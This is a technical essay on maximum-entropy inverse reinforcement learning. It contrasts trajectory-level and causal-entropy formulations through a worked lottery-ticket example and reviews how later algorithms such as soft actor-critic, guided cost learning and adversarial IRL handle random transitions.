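(Step 5 as written here corrects a slip in the 2008 paper, which has the subscripts of the two states swapped.)

Taking the logarithm of step 2 gives the log-mean-exp backup, so the first three steps produce the path posterior's optimistic policy. But step 5 counts visits by running that policy through the true dynamics, while the likelihood's gradient requires visit counts under the posterior dynamics.

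With θ = 1, the agent wins in 8.5% of episodes under the forward pass but in 80.4% under the path posterior. This mismatch can stop the algorithm from finding any answer. The table shows the expected payoff under each, which should equal the player's 0.9.

| Weight θ | Probability of buying | Payoff from the forward pass | Payoff under the path posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.75 |
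| 0.107 | 0.490 | 0.755 | 0.90 |
| 0.162 | 0.489 | 0.756 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.853 | 0.574 | 4.17 |
| 3 | almost 1 | 0.500 | 5.00 |

The payoff from the forward pass never exceeds 0.756, which is below the player's average, so every gradient step raises θ, and θ grows without limit. The learner ends up always buying a ticket, although the player bought one only one time in five. If the gradient used the path posterior's own payoff instead, the fit would stop at θ = 0.107.

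### The 2009 formula and its missing logarithm

A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a 2009 symposium paper, described their earlier treatment of randomness as approximate and offered an exact one. They define an "uncontrolled" distribution over paths, proportional to the product of the dynamics terms, and maximise the entropy of the model's paths relative to it. They give the solution as

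Z(s) = Σₐ exp(θ · f(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) Z(s'))

The average over next states is now inside the exponential, where the causal model has it. However, the stated objective doesn't lead there. If the model may use any distribution over paths that matches the features, the maximiser is the path posterior again, with the average outside the exponential:

Z(s) = Σₐ exp(θ · f(s,a)) × Σ P(s'|s,a) Z(s')

To move the average inside, we must constrain the model's paths to follow the true transition probabilities, so that only the policy can vary. The relative entropy then equals the causal entropy. Ziebart and colleagues didn't state this constraint in 2009.

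Even with the constraint, the printed formula is wrong, because the exponent should contain the average of log Z(s'), not the average of Z(s'). The paper's formula for deterministic problems, in which Z(s) is the sum over actions of exp(θ · f(s,a)) × Z(s'), confirms this. Moving Z(s') into the exponent turns it into log Z(s').

The error is large even when there is only one action and it always earns zero reward. There is then one path with a weight of 1, so Z should stay at 1 however long the episode lasts. Under the printed formula, Z grows from 1 to 2.7, then 15.2, then 3.8 million as the episode gets longer. For the ticket with θ = 1, the printed formula gives a 0.999998 probability of buying. With the logarithm restored, it gives 0.378, the same as the causal policy.

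*Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the recursion in terms of soft values, averaging V(s') inside the exponential. This agrees with the corrected formula because V is log Z. The missing logarithm in the 2009 formula is probably a misprint, and the formula is probably an early statement of the causal backup. The 2020 paper introduces that backup as the way to make each path's probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, but the backup does this only in deterministic environments.

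### A proper derivation of the 2008 model

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the 2008 model. They prove that, among all distributions over feasible paths that match the demonstrated features, the path posterior has the smallest KL divergence from the dynamics. The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, which turn the constraints into penalty terms. Writing ρ for the product of a path's dynamics terms, as before, and setting the derivative with respect to each path's probability to zero gives

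log p(path) − log ρ(path) − θ · f(path) + constant = 0

so p is proportional to ρ × exp(θ · f). The derivation doesn't assume that randomness has little effect or that Z is constant. The model that Ziebart and colleagues presented as an approximation in 2008 is therefore the exact solution to the problem that they described in words in 2009.

The proof resembles an earlier one in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011). They minimise the divergence from the distribution of paths that a baseline policy produces in the real environment, and require the features to match only within a tolerance. Snoswell and colleagues show that, if all paths have the same length, the 2008 model is the special case in which the baseline policy chooses actions uniformly.

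Boularias and colleagues wanted a method that works without a model of the environment. They run some policy, record the paths, and weight each one by exp(θ · f) times the ratio of the baseline's action probabilities to those of the policy they ran. The transition probabilities appear in both the target distribution and the sampling distribution, so they cancel. The optimism remains, because lucky paths still get exponentially more weight, but it may not show up in a small sample. Ten purchases of the ticket include no winner 35% of the time. In that case, with θ = 1, the estimated probability of buying is 27% instead of 85%.

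The method did well in two simulations with random outcomes. In a car race, accelerating or braking worked 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. From ten demonstrations, both relative-entropy IRL and a version of the 2008 model with learned dynamics recovered rewards close to the true one. On a 50 × 50 grid where moves succeeded 70% of the time, relative-entropy IRL succeeded again, but the 2008 model missed the reward for reaching the goal, which Boularias and colleagues attribute to inaccurate learned dynamics. These results show that a trajectory-level fit can recover a useful reward in a random environment, but not that the fitted model's own policy performs well, because Boularias and colleagues passed each learned reward to an ordinary planner that used the true transition probabilities.

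### What exact inference improves

Snoswell and colleagues also show that the published algorithm computes the wrong feature totals for its own model. In their counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability. The forward pass then gives every state the same number of expected visits, whatever the rewards, but under the path posterior, states with higher rewards get more visits. With two states whose rewards are 1 and 0, the path posterior probability that the agent is in the better state at the last step is 73%.

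This is correct as a statement about the gradient. But an agent in that environment would spend half its time in each state, since its actions have no effect. The forward pass therefore correctly computes how often the agent would visit each state in the environment, but these frequencies differ from the ones the model predicts.

Their replacement propagates the exponentiated rewards both forward and backward, which gives the exact expected visits under the path posterior. They tested it on FrozenLake, a 16-cell grid of slippery ice where the agent tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole. For each learned reward, they found the optimal policy and measured how far its value under the true reward falls below that of the best policy, summed over all starting cells. The table gives averages over 50 repeats with 50 demonstrations each.

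| Algorithm | Value lost | Log-likelihood of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 55.2 | −133 |
| Published in 2008 | 634.0 | −336 |
| Revised manuscript, 2010 | 596.7 | −365 |

The 2010 manuscript revises the 2008 paper and is separate from the 2010 paper on causal entropy. The comparison therefore shows that computing the trajectory-level model exactly is much better than mixing it with the true dynamics, but it does not include a causal method.

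Snoswell and colleagues also fitted a model to taxi trips in Porto, with 13,551 trips for training and 5,808 for testing. Exact inference predicted routes better than the 2008 algorithm, which did far worse than choosing the shortest route. A plausible reason is that the trips varied in length, which the older algorithm could not handle. Exact inference also reweights the random starting points, which the older algorithm does not do. The mismatch between the two kinds of dynamics can't be the reason, because the transitions here were deterministic.

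### Matched features without a matching policy

Snoswell and colleagues interpret the path posterior as a policy that can change over time. This works only if some policy can produce its paths. Anahtarci and colleagues note that the solution to a maximum-entropy problem over paths might not factor into a policy and the true dynamics. Fitting the ticket player's data gives an example:

| | Player | Fitted path distribution (θ = 0.107) | Its policy with real tickets |
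|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.80 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| Ticket, win | 0.02 | 0.078 | 0.049 |
| Ticket, lose | 0.18 | 0.412 | 0.441 |
| Average payoff | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.755 |

The fitted distribution matches the player's average payoff, as required, but only because tickets win 16% of the time under it. At the tickets' real odds, its policy earns 0.755. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues said that matching features guarantees the learner the same performance as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights. That guarantee comes from Abbeel and Ng's argument about policies, and it doesn't apply when no policy can produce the distribution that matches the features.

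More detailed features can remove this problem but create another. If each of the three endings has its own feature and weight, the model can match the player's frequencies exactly, and a policy that buys 20% of the time produces them. Each ending's fitted reward is the log of the ratio of its observed frequency to its dynamics term, plus a constant. The ratios are 0.8 for Safe, 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 for a win and 0.18/0.9 = 0.2 for a loss, so the fit gives winning and losing the same reward.

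The player's tickets won exactly as often as the odds predict. If five of the 20 had won, the fitted reward for winning would exceed the reward for losing by log 3 = 1.10. The fitted difference in reward between two outcomes of the same draw therefore measures how lucky the demonstrator was. In a footnote, Ziebart and colleagues suggest removing the effect of luck from the demonstrated totals by running the fitted policy in the MDP. For the ticket, this would bring the difference back to zero, which still wouldn't reflect how the player feels about winning.

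Something similar may explain another result from FrozenLake. The ice is slippery, so even the best policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes. When Snoswell and colleagues used all the episodes as demonstrations, exact inference never recovered a perfect reward, however many they supplied. When they kept only the successful episodes, the loss fell to zero. A trajectory-level model treats falling into a hole as partly the agent's choice, so unlucky falls make holes look less bad than they are. With the failed episodes removed, the demonstrations look as if they came from an agent that never slips into a hole, which is close to what the model assumes.

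The trajectory-level formula is still taught. In their 2026 textbook, Gammelli and colleagues explain that the plain exponential holds only in deterministic environments. For random ones, they multiply it by the transition probabilities and fit the weights by maximum likelihood, without using causal entropy. Osa and colleagues, by contrast, called the resulting bias one of the method's main theoretical drawbacks.

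## Fitting a reward with causal entropy

The player who took Safe 80 times out of 100 averaged 0.9. The path posterior could match that average only by letting tickets win 16% of the time, and the 2008 algorithm did not converge. The fit becomes easy if the model may vary only the policy. With weight θ on money, a causal policy buys a ticket with odds of exp(0.5θ − θ). Setting these odds to 0.2/0.8 gives θ = 2.77. At the tickets' real win rate, the fitted policy buys 20% of the time and averages 0.9, as the player did.

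### The Lagrangian and the policy

Ziebart and colleagues posed the general version of this problem in 2010. The unknowns are the probabilities of each action given the states and actions so far, and the dynamics P(S||A) are an input. Writing f̃ for the demonstrated average feature totals, the task is to

maximise H(A||S) subject to E[f(path)] = f̃

with action probabilities that sum to 1 after every history. Adding a multiplier θ for each feature gives the Lagrangian:

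L(π,θ) = H(A||S) + θ · (E[f(path)] − f̃)

For a fixed θ, the term θ · f̃ is constant, so the best policy maximises causal entropy plus the expected total of θ · f. Here θ · f acts as a reward, although the problem was stated without one. The weights are penalties for missing the feature targets, and Gleave and Toyer consider it only "(somewhat) justified" to read them as what the demonstrator wants.

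To find the policy, Gleave and Toyer differentiate L with respect to each action probability πₜ(a|s). Changing this probability matters only if the agent reaches state s at step t, so the probability of being there multiplies the entropy and feature terms. Dividing by it and setting the derivative to zero gives

log πₜ(a|s) = θ · f(s,a) + E[later rewards minus later log π terms | s,a] − cₜ(s)

where cₜ(s) collects everything that doesn't depend on the action. Call the first two terms Q(s,a). The probabilities sum to 1 only if cₜ(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), which is the soft value V(s). Substituting Q − V for the later log π terms reduces the expectation to E[V(s')], the expected-value backup. The dynamics appear in this derivation only as fixed weights in an average.

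Anahtarci and colleagues point out that several papers misstate the solution as the path posterior, in which each path's probability is proportional to its dynamics terms times its exponentiated reward. They replace the reward with Q, but the factor at each step should be exp(Q − V). V differs from state to state, so it can't be absorbed into an overall constant.

### Two passes and a gradient

Let g(θ) be the value of L at the best policy for θ. The right weights minimise g. Small changes to the best policy have no first-order effect on L, so the gradient of g comes only from the explicit θ term and equals E[f(path)] − f̃. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collected more of than the policy does on average.

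Each update takes two passes through the episode:

1. Work backward from the last step to find the causal policy π, with θ · f(s,a) as the reward.
2. Work forward from the starting distribution, running π through the true dynamics to find Dₜ(s), the probability of being in state s at step t.
3. Add up the features, weighted by Dₜ(s) π(a|s), to get the model's expected totals.
4. Add a multiple of the demonstrated totals minus the expected totals to θ, and repeat.

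(The 2010 paper's forward step has an action symbol where the next state belongs.) The forward pass is the same as in the 2008 algorithm. Only the backward pass has changed, so that both passes now use the true odds. For the ticket player, with a step size of 10, the updates go like this:

| Weight θ | Probability of buying | Expected payoff | Shortfall from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.150 |
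| 1.50 | 0.321 | 0.840 | 0.060 |
| 2.10 | 0.259 | 0.871 | 0.029 |
| 2.40 | 0.232 | 0.884 | 0.016 |
| 2.77 (limit) | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0 |

Gleave and Toyer derive the same gradient by maximum likelihood. If the demonstrator's transitions follow the true dynamics, matching features is equivalent to choosing the θ that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. The likelihood version can also be used when a neural network replaces θ · f. The method then loses its maximum-entropy justification, but they find that it still seems to work well in practice. With a discount factor γ, they raise the probability of the action at step t to the power γᵗ, so later actions count for less. The result is no longer a proper probability distribution, but its gradient is correct.

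The theory requires that some policy can meet the targets while giving every action a positive probability. A player who never buys a ticket averages exactly 1, and no finite θ produces that average. Ziebart and colleagues suggest letting the constraints hold only approximately. If the model's average may be off by 0.01, the fitted policy buys a ticket 2% of the time and θ is 7.78.

### Is the problem convex?

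Whether the optimisation is convex depends on the variables used. Ziebart and colleagues correctly say that it is convex, and Gleave and Toyer, using different variables, are also right that what looks like the same problem "is not convex in general".

Suppose an agent enters a shop with probability x and, once inside, buys something with probability y. The demonstrator made a purchase in 25% of episodes, so the model must satisfy xy = 0.25. Two solutions are x = 1, y = 0.25 and x = 0.25, y = 1. In a convex problem, the midpoint between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. Here the midpoint is x = y = 0.625, which gives a purchase rate of 39%, so the problem is not convex in x and y.

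Now describe the same two policies by the probabilities of whole action sequences:

| | Stay out | Enter and leave | Enter and buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enter, buy a quarter of the time | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Enter a quarter of the time, always buy | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

This midpoint, which corresponds to x = 0.625 and y = 0.4, keeps the purchase rate at 25% and happens to be the maximum causal entropy solution. With random dynamics, the entries become the causally conditioned probabilities P(A||S). Expected features are linear in P(A||S), because the environment's factor P(S||A) only supplies fixed coefficients, and causal entropy is concave in P(A||S). Ziebart and colleagues state the problem with the per-step probabilities as the unknowns, but their proof uses P(A||S). Gleave and Toyer work with the per-step policy, so the expected features contain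 products of unknowns.

The disagreement doesn't affect the algorithm. For each policy, L is linear in θ, and g(θ) is the maximum of L over all policies, so g is convex whichever variables describe the policy. Every policy has a matching P(A||S), and every P(A||S) determines a policy except in situations that the policy never reaches. The maximum is therefore the same in both descriptions, so Gleave and Toyer can use a convex-optimisation method even though the problem isn't convex as they write it.

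### Why the worst-case guarantee holds

The fitted policy also solves the forecasting game in which an adversary chooses any demonstrator who matches the known feature averages. The proof depends on a cancellation that Gleave and Toyer use in their likelihood argument. The log-probability that the causal policy gives to a sequence of actions is

Σ [θ · f(sₜ,aₜ) + E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ,aₜ] − V(sₜ)]

When we average this over a demonstrator's paths, each expected V cancels the V subtracted at the next step, leaving θ · f̃ minus the soft value of the starting state. The forecaster's expected loss is the negative of this difference, so it is the same for every demonstrator with feature totals f̃.

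One of those demonstrators follows the causal policy itself, so this common loss equals that policy's causal entropy. Any other forecast has at least as large a loss on that demonstrator, because the extra loss is a KL divergence, which is never negative. So no forecast can guarantee a smaller loss.

Suppose the shop also sells a token worth 0.5 for certain. A player who averages 0.9 still takes Safe 80% of the time, but the other 20% could be tickets, tokens or any mixture of the two. The causal model assigns a probability of 10% each to the ticket and the token, and its expected loss is 0.64 whatever the mixture.

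Maximising the entropy of whole paths under the true odds favours the ticket, because its outcome is unpredictable. The ticket gets 11.6% and the token 8.4%, so the loss rises to 0.67 against a player who buys only tokens. The other competing method, which Ziebart and colleagues call a "latent CRF", is a conditional random field that sums over possible future states and so uses the path posterior's policy. Its loss against the token buyer is at least 1.07 for every choice of θ. The cancellation fails because log E[exp V(s')] exceeds E[V(s')] by an amount that depends on the action, so two players with the same average payoff no longer give the same loss.

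*Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Chen and Ziebart, 2013) proves the result by swapping the order of the two players' moves. The paper uses it for the opposite problem, in which the policy is known and the dynamics are not. Its model maximises the entropy of the environment's responses and holds the agent's policy fixed. Under the principle, then, the modeller holds fixed whichever process is already known, whether that is the environment or the agent.

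The guarantee applies only to predictions, and only if the modeller has the correct dynamics and feature averages. It doesn't ensure that θ is close to the demonstrator's true reward.

### A test with pursuers and evaders

Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal model with the latent CRF on a simulated game in which three agents move around a four-by-four grid. Each agent has a mobility between 0.2 and 1, the chance that an attempted move succeeds, and a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others. There is no capture, so the agents keep moving after they meet. In some games, one evader helped its pursuer corner a second evader that the pursuer valued more, to spare itself.

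The simulated agents followed policies optimal for a randomly drawn time horizon, which made their behaviour somewhat unpredictable. For each of six settings of the mobilities and utilities, the models learned from five paths of 40 steps and then predicted the actions in one more path. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actions the agents took. The causal model consistently had lower perplexity than the latent CRF across the three agents and six settings.

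Ziebart and colleagues explain that an agent in the latent CRF chooses its next state by accepting a penalty of log P(s'|s,a), ignoring the true randomness of the transition. For an agent with a mobility of 0.2, a successful move has a log-probability of −1.61 and a failed one −0.22, so the penalty for success is larger by 1.39. If success gives the agent two more steps beside a partner, each worth 1, the model assigns success a probability of 65% instead of 20%. The other agents' moves are also part of the environment, so each agent can influence them in the same way.

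The explanation fits the formula, but they did not test it separately, for example by checking whether the gap grows as mobility falls. The simulated agents also maximised expected utility under the true odds, as the causal model assumes. The result shows that the causal model predicts such agents better, but it does not show how people behave.

The paper's other two experiments don't include a trajectory-level model for comparison. In one, the causal model learned to hover a simulated helicopter from five imperfect flights. A method that looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations are optimal did badly, because no such function existed. In the other, the causal model predicted a simulated mechanic's tests and repairs better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle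 of Maximum Causal Entropy*, also used data on real people, including taxi routes and weeks of indoor walking, but chance has little effect on the outcome of choosing a road or crossing a room.

### Working the ticket backward

The ticket example shows how much the choice of model can change an inferred reward. Suppose a demonstrator follows the causal policy for the original payoffs and buys 37.8% of the time. An observer knows that Safe is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, and wants to infer the prize w from a very large number of episodes. The only free feature is whether the ticket wins, and it wins in 3.78% of episodes.

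Under the causal model, the odds of buying are exp(0.1w − 1). The observed odds are 0.378/0.622 = exp(−0.5), so 0.1w = 0.5 and w = 5, which is correct.

The 2008 algorithm computes its policy with log-mean-exp and then runs it through the true dynamics. To match the wins, it must also buy 37.8% of the time, so

0.1 × eʷ + 0.9 = e^0.5

which gives w = 2.01. The model overvalues gambles, so a smaller prize is enough to explain the same number of purchases. A latent CRF fitted to the demonstrator's actions makes the same error here.

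Exact path likelihood sets the posterior probability of the winning path to 0.0378:

0.1 × eʷ / (e¹ + 0.1 × eʷ + 0.9) = 0.0378

The solution is w = 0.35. This fit also has to account for the 90% of tickets that lost. Under the model, a prize of 5 would make 94% of tickets win, so the losses look like evidence that the demonstrator hardly cared about winning.

| Method | Inferred prize | Policy's probability of buying | Chance of winning under the model's posterior dynamics |
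|---|---|---|---|
| Causal entropy | 5.00 | 0.378 | – |
| 2008 algorithm | 2.01 | 0.378 | 0.45 |
| Exact path likelihood | 0.35 | 0.277 | 0.14 |

The 2008 algorithm reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly in this example, so checking its predictions on the same ticket would not reveal the error, but changing the odds would. If the shop starts selling tickets that win half the time, a ticket is worth 2.5 to the demonstrator. An assistant that had learned a prize of 2.01 would value it at 1.007 and be almost indifferent between the ticket and Safe. An assistant that had learned a prize of 0.35 would never buy it.

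Longer odds make the errors worse. For the jackpot, which pays 50 with probability 0.01, the demonstrator again buys 37.8% of the time. The causal fit recovers the payoff of 50, while the 2008 algorithm gives 4.19 and exact path likelihood gives 0.34.

The causal fit can also go wrong if the modeller matches the raw number of wins in a small sample. In 1,000 episodes with 378 purchases, we expect about 38 wins, but we will see 45 or more about one time in eight. To match 45 wins at the true odds, the policy has to buy 45% of the time, which gives an estimated prize of 8. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by computing the demonstrated totals from the demonstrator's choices and the known dynamics, so each purchase counts as 0.1 of a win and the estimate returns to 5. Fitting the action probabilities directly has the same effect.

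If the value of losing is also unknown, one ticket can't determine both values. Fitting the causal model establishes only that 0.1 × (value of winning) + 0.9 × (value of losing) = 0.5. The values could be 5 and 0, or 0.5 and 0.5, or 50 and −5. A second ticket with a 20% chance of winning would help, since the demonstrator would buy it 50% of the time with values of 5 and 0 but only 37.8% of the time with 0.5 and 0.5. Exact path likelihood gives a definite answer from the first ticket, 0.5 for both outcomes, whereas the causal model correctly leaves the two values undetermined.

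Both kinds of fit described here produce a distribution over behaviour and a single set of weights. Gammelli and colleagues' 2026 textbook instead introduces maximum-entropy IRL as a search for a distribution over reward functions. Bayesian IRL would produce such a distribution, keeping all the combinations on that line as candidates, but Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments.

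### The risky path, checked

In Gleave and Toyer's gamble, the goal is worth 1 and the bad state −100. The safe route takes two steps. The shortcut takes one, with equal chances of reaching the goal or the bad state. They state that the trajectory-level model favours the shortcut when the discount factor γ is small enough, but they don't say how small.

In their definition of return, the reward from the first step has no discount and the reward from the second is multiplied by γ. If each final state pays once, the weights are

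shortcut: 0.5 × e¹ + 0.5 × e^−100 = 1.36

safe route: e^γ

The shortcut wins when γ is below 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, so the claim is correct only for an agent that discounts very steeply. Without discounting, the trajectory-level policy still takes the shortcut a third of the time, although the shortcut's true average payoff is −49.5. The causal policy takes it less than once in 10²¹ attempts.

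The threshold depends on the units of reward, because the model subtracts log 2 for the lucky outcome regardless of the size of the rewards. Multiplying both rewards by 10 raises the threshold from 0.31 to 0.93. The result also depends on whether the goal gives its reward once or repeatedly. If it gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, arriving a step earlier adds exactly 1 to the discounted total. This is more than log 2, so the shortcut's weight is larger at every discount factor.

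Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, turned this example into a test for algorithms that learn from people. Their version lasts five steps, and the goal keeps paying. They gave each algorithm demonstrations from an optimal agent and repeated the test with 15 random seeds. Trajectory-level IRL did poorly and causal-entropy IRL did well. (Their appendix gives the shortcut's outcomes as the intermediate state and the goal. This would make the shortcut harmless, so the main text's version is probably the one they ran.)

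Freire and colleagues report that both IRL methods learned rewards that depend only on the state, which may explain how an algorithm could learn to take the shortcut even though the demonstrator never does. However low the bad state's reward is, its exponential can't fall below zero, so it removes at most half of the shortcut's weight. To make the safe route clearly better, the trajectory-level model has to raise the reward of the intermediate state. But the agent is allowed to wait there, and with a higher reward it would wait instead of going on to the goal.

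No setting of the rewards solves both problems in the trajectory-level model. If the intermediate state and the goal have equal rewards, that model takes the safe route 67% of the time and then waits at the intermediate state half the time. In the causal model, lowering the bad state's reward can reduce the shortcut's average value without limit, and it doesn't affect the choice between waiting and going on.

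### What the fit takes for granted

The causal fit assumes that the modeller and the demonstrator both know the odds. A demonstrator who values the prize at 5 and wrongly believes that the ticket wins 20% of the time values the ticket at 1 and buys it half the time. A modeller who assumes 10% would infer that the demonstrator values the prize at 10, mistaking a false belief for a stronger desire.

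It also assumes that the demonstrator is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff. Whether this is true of a particular person has to be tested. Suppose the prize is really 5, but the demonstrator values gambles by log-mean-exp and so buys 85% of the time. The causal fit then infers a prize of 27.6. If the demonstrator is instead cautious, with a risk parameter of −1, it infers 1.05.

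When outcomes are certain, the causal model also assumes, like the 2008 model, that equally good routes are equally probable. Ziebart and colleagues presented this as an advantage, but *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats it as a defect because routes can resemble each other. If two of three equally good routes differ only in the last few metres, a driver probably thinks of them as one route, so each of those two should have a probability close to a quarter, and the third close to a half.

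The remedy in that paper replaces log π(a|s) in the causal entropy with ν(s) + μ(s) log π(a|s), where the modeller can fit ν and μ to the data. In effect, μ gives each state its own temperature. If μ is nearly zero at the fork where the two similar routes separate, having two ways to continue adds almost nothing to the value of reaching the fork, and the model gives the routes the desired shares. The recursion still has a closed form, and a version of the worst-case guarantee still holds. The generalised model recovered rewards and paths better than the standard models on taxi records and a grid world.

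### Extensions

Several extensions relax the requirement to know the dynamics or see the demonstrator clearly. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) estimates the dynamics from experience and builds the estimated transitions into the learned reward. This brings back the problem of wrong odds, since any error in the estimated chance of winning becomes an error in the learned prize. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) extends the causal algorithm to noisy observations of the demonstrator by alternating between estimating what the demonstrator did and refitting the reward.

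Constraint inference takes the reward as known and infers what the demonstrator refuses to do. Most earlier methods used the non-causal principle, but researchers have since derived a causal version that handles continuous states and actions with random dynamics. The risky path suggests why the causal version matters. People often respect a constraint by staying well away from anything that might lead to a violation, as when a driver slows down long before an icy bend. Such caution is hard to explain with a trajectory-level model, because ruling out the bad outcome removes only that outcome's share of an action's weight.

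When episodes never end, the fit uses discounted causal entropy. Anahtarci and colleagues credit this approach to Zhou and colleagues (2018) and extend it to mean-field games, which have so many players that each one responds only to the overall distribution of the others. They assume that both this distribution and the dynamics are known.

One of their examples is a computer virus. An unprotected healthy machine becomes infected with probability 0.9 at each step, and its owner can pay for a repair that guarantees a healthy machine at the next step. In equilibrium, 65% of machines are healthy, and owners always repair infected machines but leave healthy ones alone 61% of the time. The causal fit used the demonstrated feature totals and the share of infected machines, and it recovered a figure of 60.9% for leaving healthy machines alone. Anahtarci and colleagues caution that the match is so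 close because these features almost determine the policy. With other features, the fitted policy could differ a lot from the demonstrated one and still be an equilibrium.

With only a few players, each player's reward affects how the others behave. In the pursuit game, maximising the joint causal entropy of all three agents would have been a nonconvex problem unless the agents shared a utility function. Ziebart and colleagues therefore fitted one agent at a time, holding the others' estimated policies fixed, even though the result might not be the best one. Their 2013 journal version also uses causal entropy to compute equilibrium strategies in sequential games.

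*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* applies the principle to correlated equilibria, in which each player receives a recommended action through a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring it. A game can have many such equilibria, and maximising causal entropy selects a unique one, which minimises the worst-case log loss of someone predicting the players' actions. Equivalently, it maximises the guaranteed growth rate of a gambler's wealth when betting on those actions at uniform odds.

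## Telling which version a learning algorithm uses

The fits so far relied on a full list of states and known odds. Most working algorithms have neither, and learn from sampled episodes, usually with a neural network. An algorithm's name is no more reliable a guide to the version it uses than an objective's name was, so we have to read its update rule to see how it handles random outcomes. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), for example, cites the 2008 IRL paper and Ziebart's 2010 thesis as work in one framework, although the two give the ticket different values.

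### Where the average happens

Three checks are usually enough.

1. Find where the value of the next state, or the return from the rest of the episode, enters the update. A causal algorithm averages it over chance outcomes before exponentiating anything. A trajectory-level algorithm exponentiates first and averages afterwards.
2. Find what the probabilities sum to 1 over. A causal policy normalises over the actions in each state separately. The path posterior divides by a single Z, which sums over chance outcomes as well as choices.
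3. Look at the loss function and at the data that feed it, because either can do the averaging without any visible expectation sign.

The third check, on the training targets, most often gives a surprising result. A network trained with squared error learns the average of its targets. If each target is the value of one sampled next state, the network learns 0.5 for the ticket. If each target is the exponential of that value, the network learns 15.74, whose log is 2.76.

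If a programmer tries to implement the log-mean-exp backup with only one sampled next state per update, the target is just V(s'), because the log of the exponential of a single number is that number. Minimizing squared error then produces the causal backup instead. An algorithm is optimistic about random outcomes only if it uses an exponentiated target, an average inside a logarithm, or weights on whole episodes.

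It can also come from the data. Sampled next states reflect the true odds only if they appear at their natural frequencies. If someone cleans a dataset by deleting half of the losing tickets, the apparent chance of winning rises from 10% to 18%, and even a perfectly causal update learns a value of 0.91 for the ticket.

### Algorithms from 2016 to 2018

Soft Q-learning, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017), expresses the optimal policy as a Boltzmann distribution, in which each action's probability is proportional to its exponentiated value. That exponential covers only actions, so the treatment of chance depends on the algorithm's recursion. Gleave and Toyer, who cite the 2017 paper for a proof that the recursion converges, write it with a plain expectation of V(s'), which makes soft Q-learning causal.

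Soft actor-critic is causal too, and easier to check. Its target for a state–action pair is

r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')], with V(s) = E[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]

where the first expectation is over the true dynamics and the second over the policy's actions. The algorithm estimates both from samples, with squared error, and no exponential touches the next state. At a temperature of 1 it would learn to buy the ticket 37.8% of the time. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues also prove, for problems with a finite set of states and actions, that alternating between evaluating the policy and improving it converges to the best policy for this objective. The proof doesn't require deterministic dynamics.

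Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel published in 2016, fits a reward by maximum likelihood under the plain exponential distribution over paths. It runs a sampling policy, weights each sampled path by exp(reward) divided by the path's probability under that policy, and uses the weighted average as the model's prediction, so it never computes the normalizing constant Z. Gleave and Toyer explain that the method is well founded only when the dynamics are deterministic.

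Otherwise, the result depends on the denominator. The sampling policy's action probabilities are known, but the dynamics usually aren't, so a natural implementation divides by the action terms alone. As in relative-entropy IRL, this gives the path posterior, which buys the ticket 85% of the time. Dividing by the dynamics terms as well would cancel them, giving free path entropy, which buys it 98% of the time. The algorithm trains its sampling policy by ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which moves the policy towards buying the ticket 38% of the time. One program can therefore contain both versions, with a causal policy producing samples for a trajectory-level reward fit.

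Adversarial IRL (Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, 2018) replaces path weights with a classifier. The classifier tries to tell the demonstrator's state–action pairs from the learner's, using

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

and the learner receives f − log π as its reward. Summed over an episode, that is a reward plus causal entropy, and the learner earns it in the real environment at the real odds. At the ideal solution, f equals the log of the demonstrator's action probabilities. For a demonstrator who buys 37.8% of the time, f is −0.47 for Safe and −0.97 for the ticket. The gap of 0.5 between them is correct.

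The method can fail when it is used to recover a reward for states that will carry over to other environments. In that case f has the form g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g should be the reward and h the soft value. Gleave and Toyer prove that this works, up to constants, if the dynamics are deterministic and "decomposable". It fails with a real ticket because the demonstrator and the learner win at the same rate, so a win gives the classifier no more evidence than a loss does about who bought the ticket. The best f is −0.97 in both cases, which forces h to be the same for winning and losing, although the demonstrator values them at 5 and 0.

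A second ticket that wins 20% of the time makes the problem worse. The demonstrator buys it more often than the first, so f should be higher after that purchase. But both tickets lead to the same winning state, so a function of the two states alone must give a win with either ticket the same value. Gleave and Toyer give this as a general reason why no suitable f(s,s') may exist when outcomes are random.

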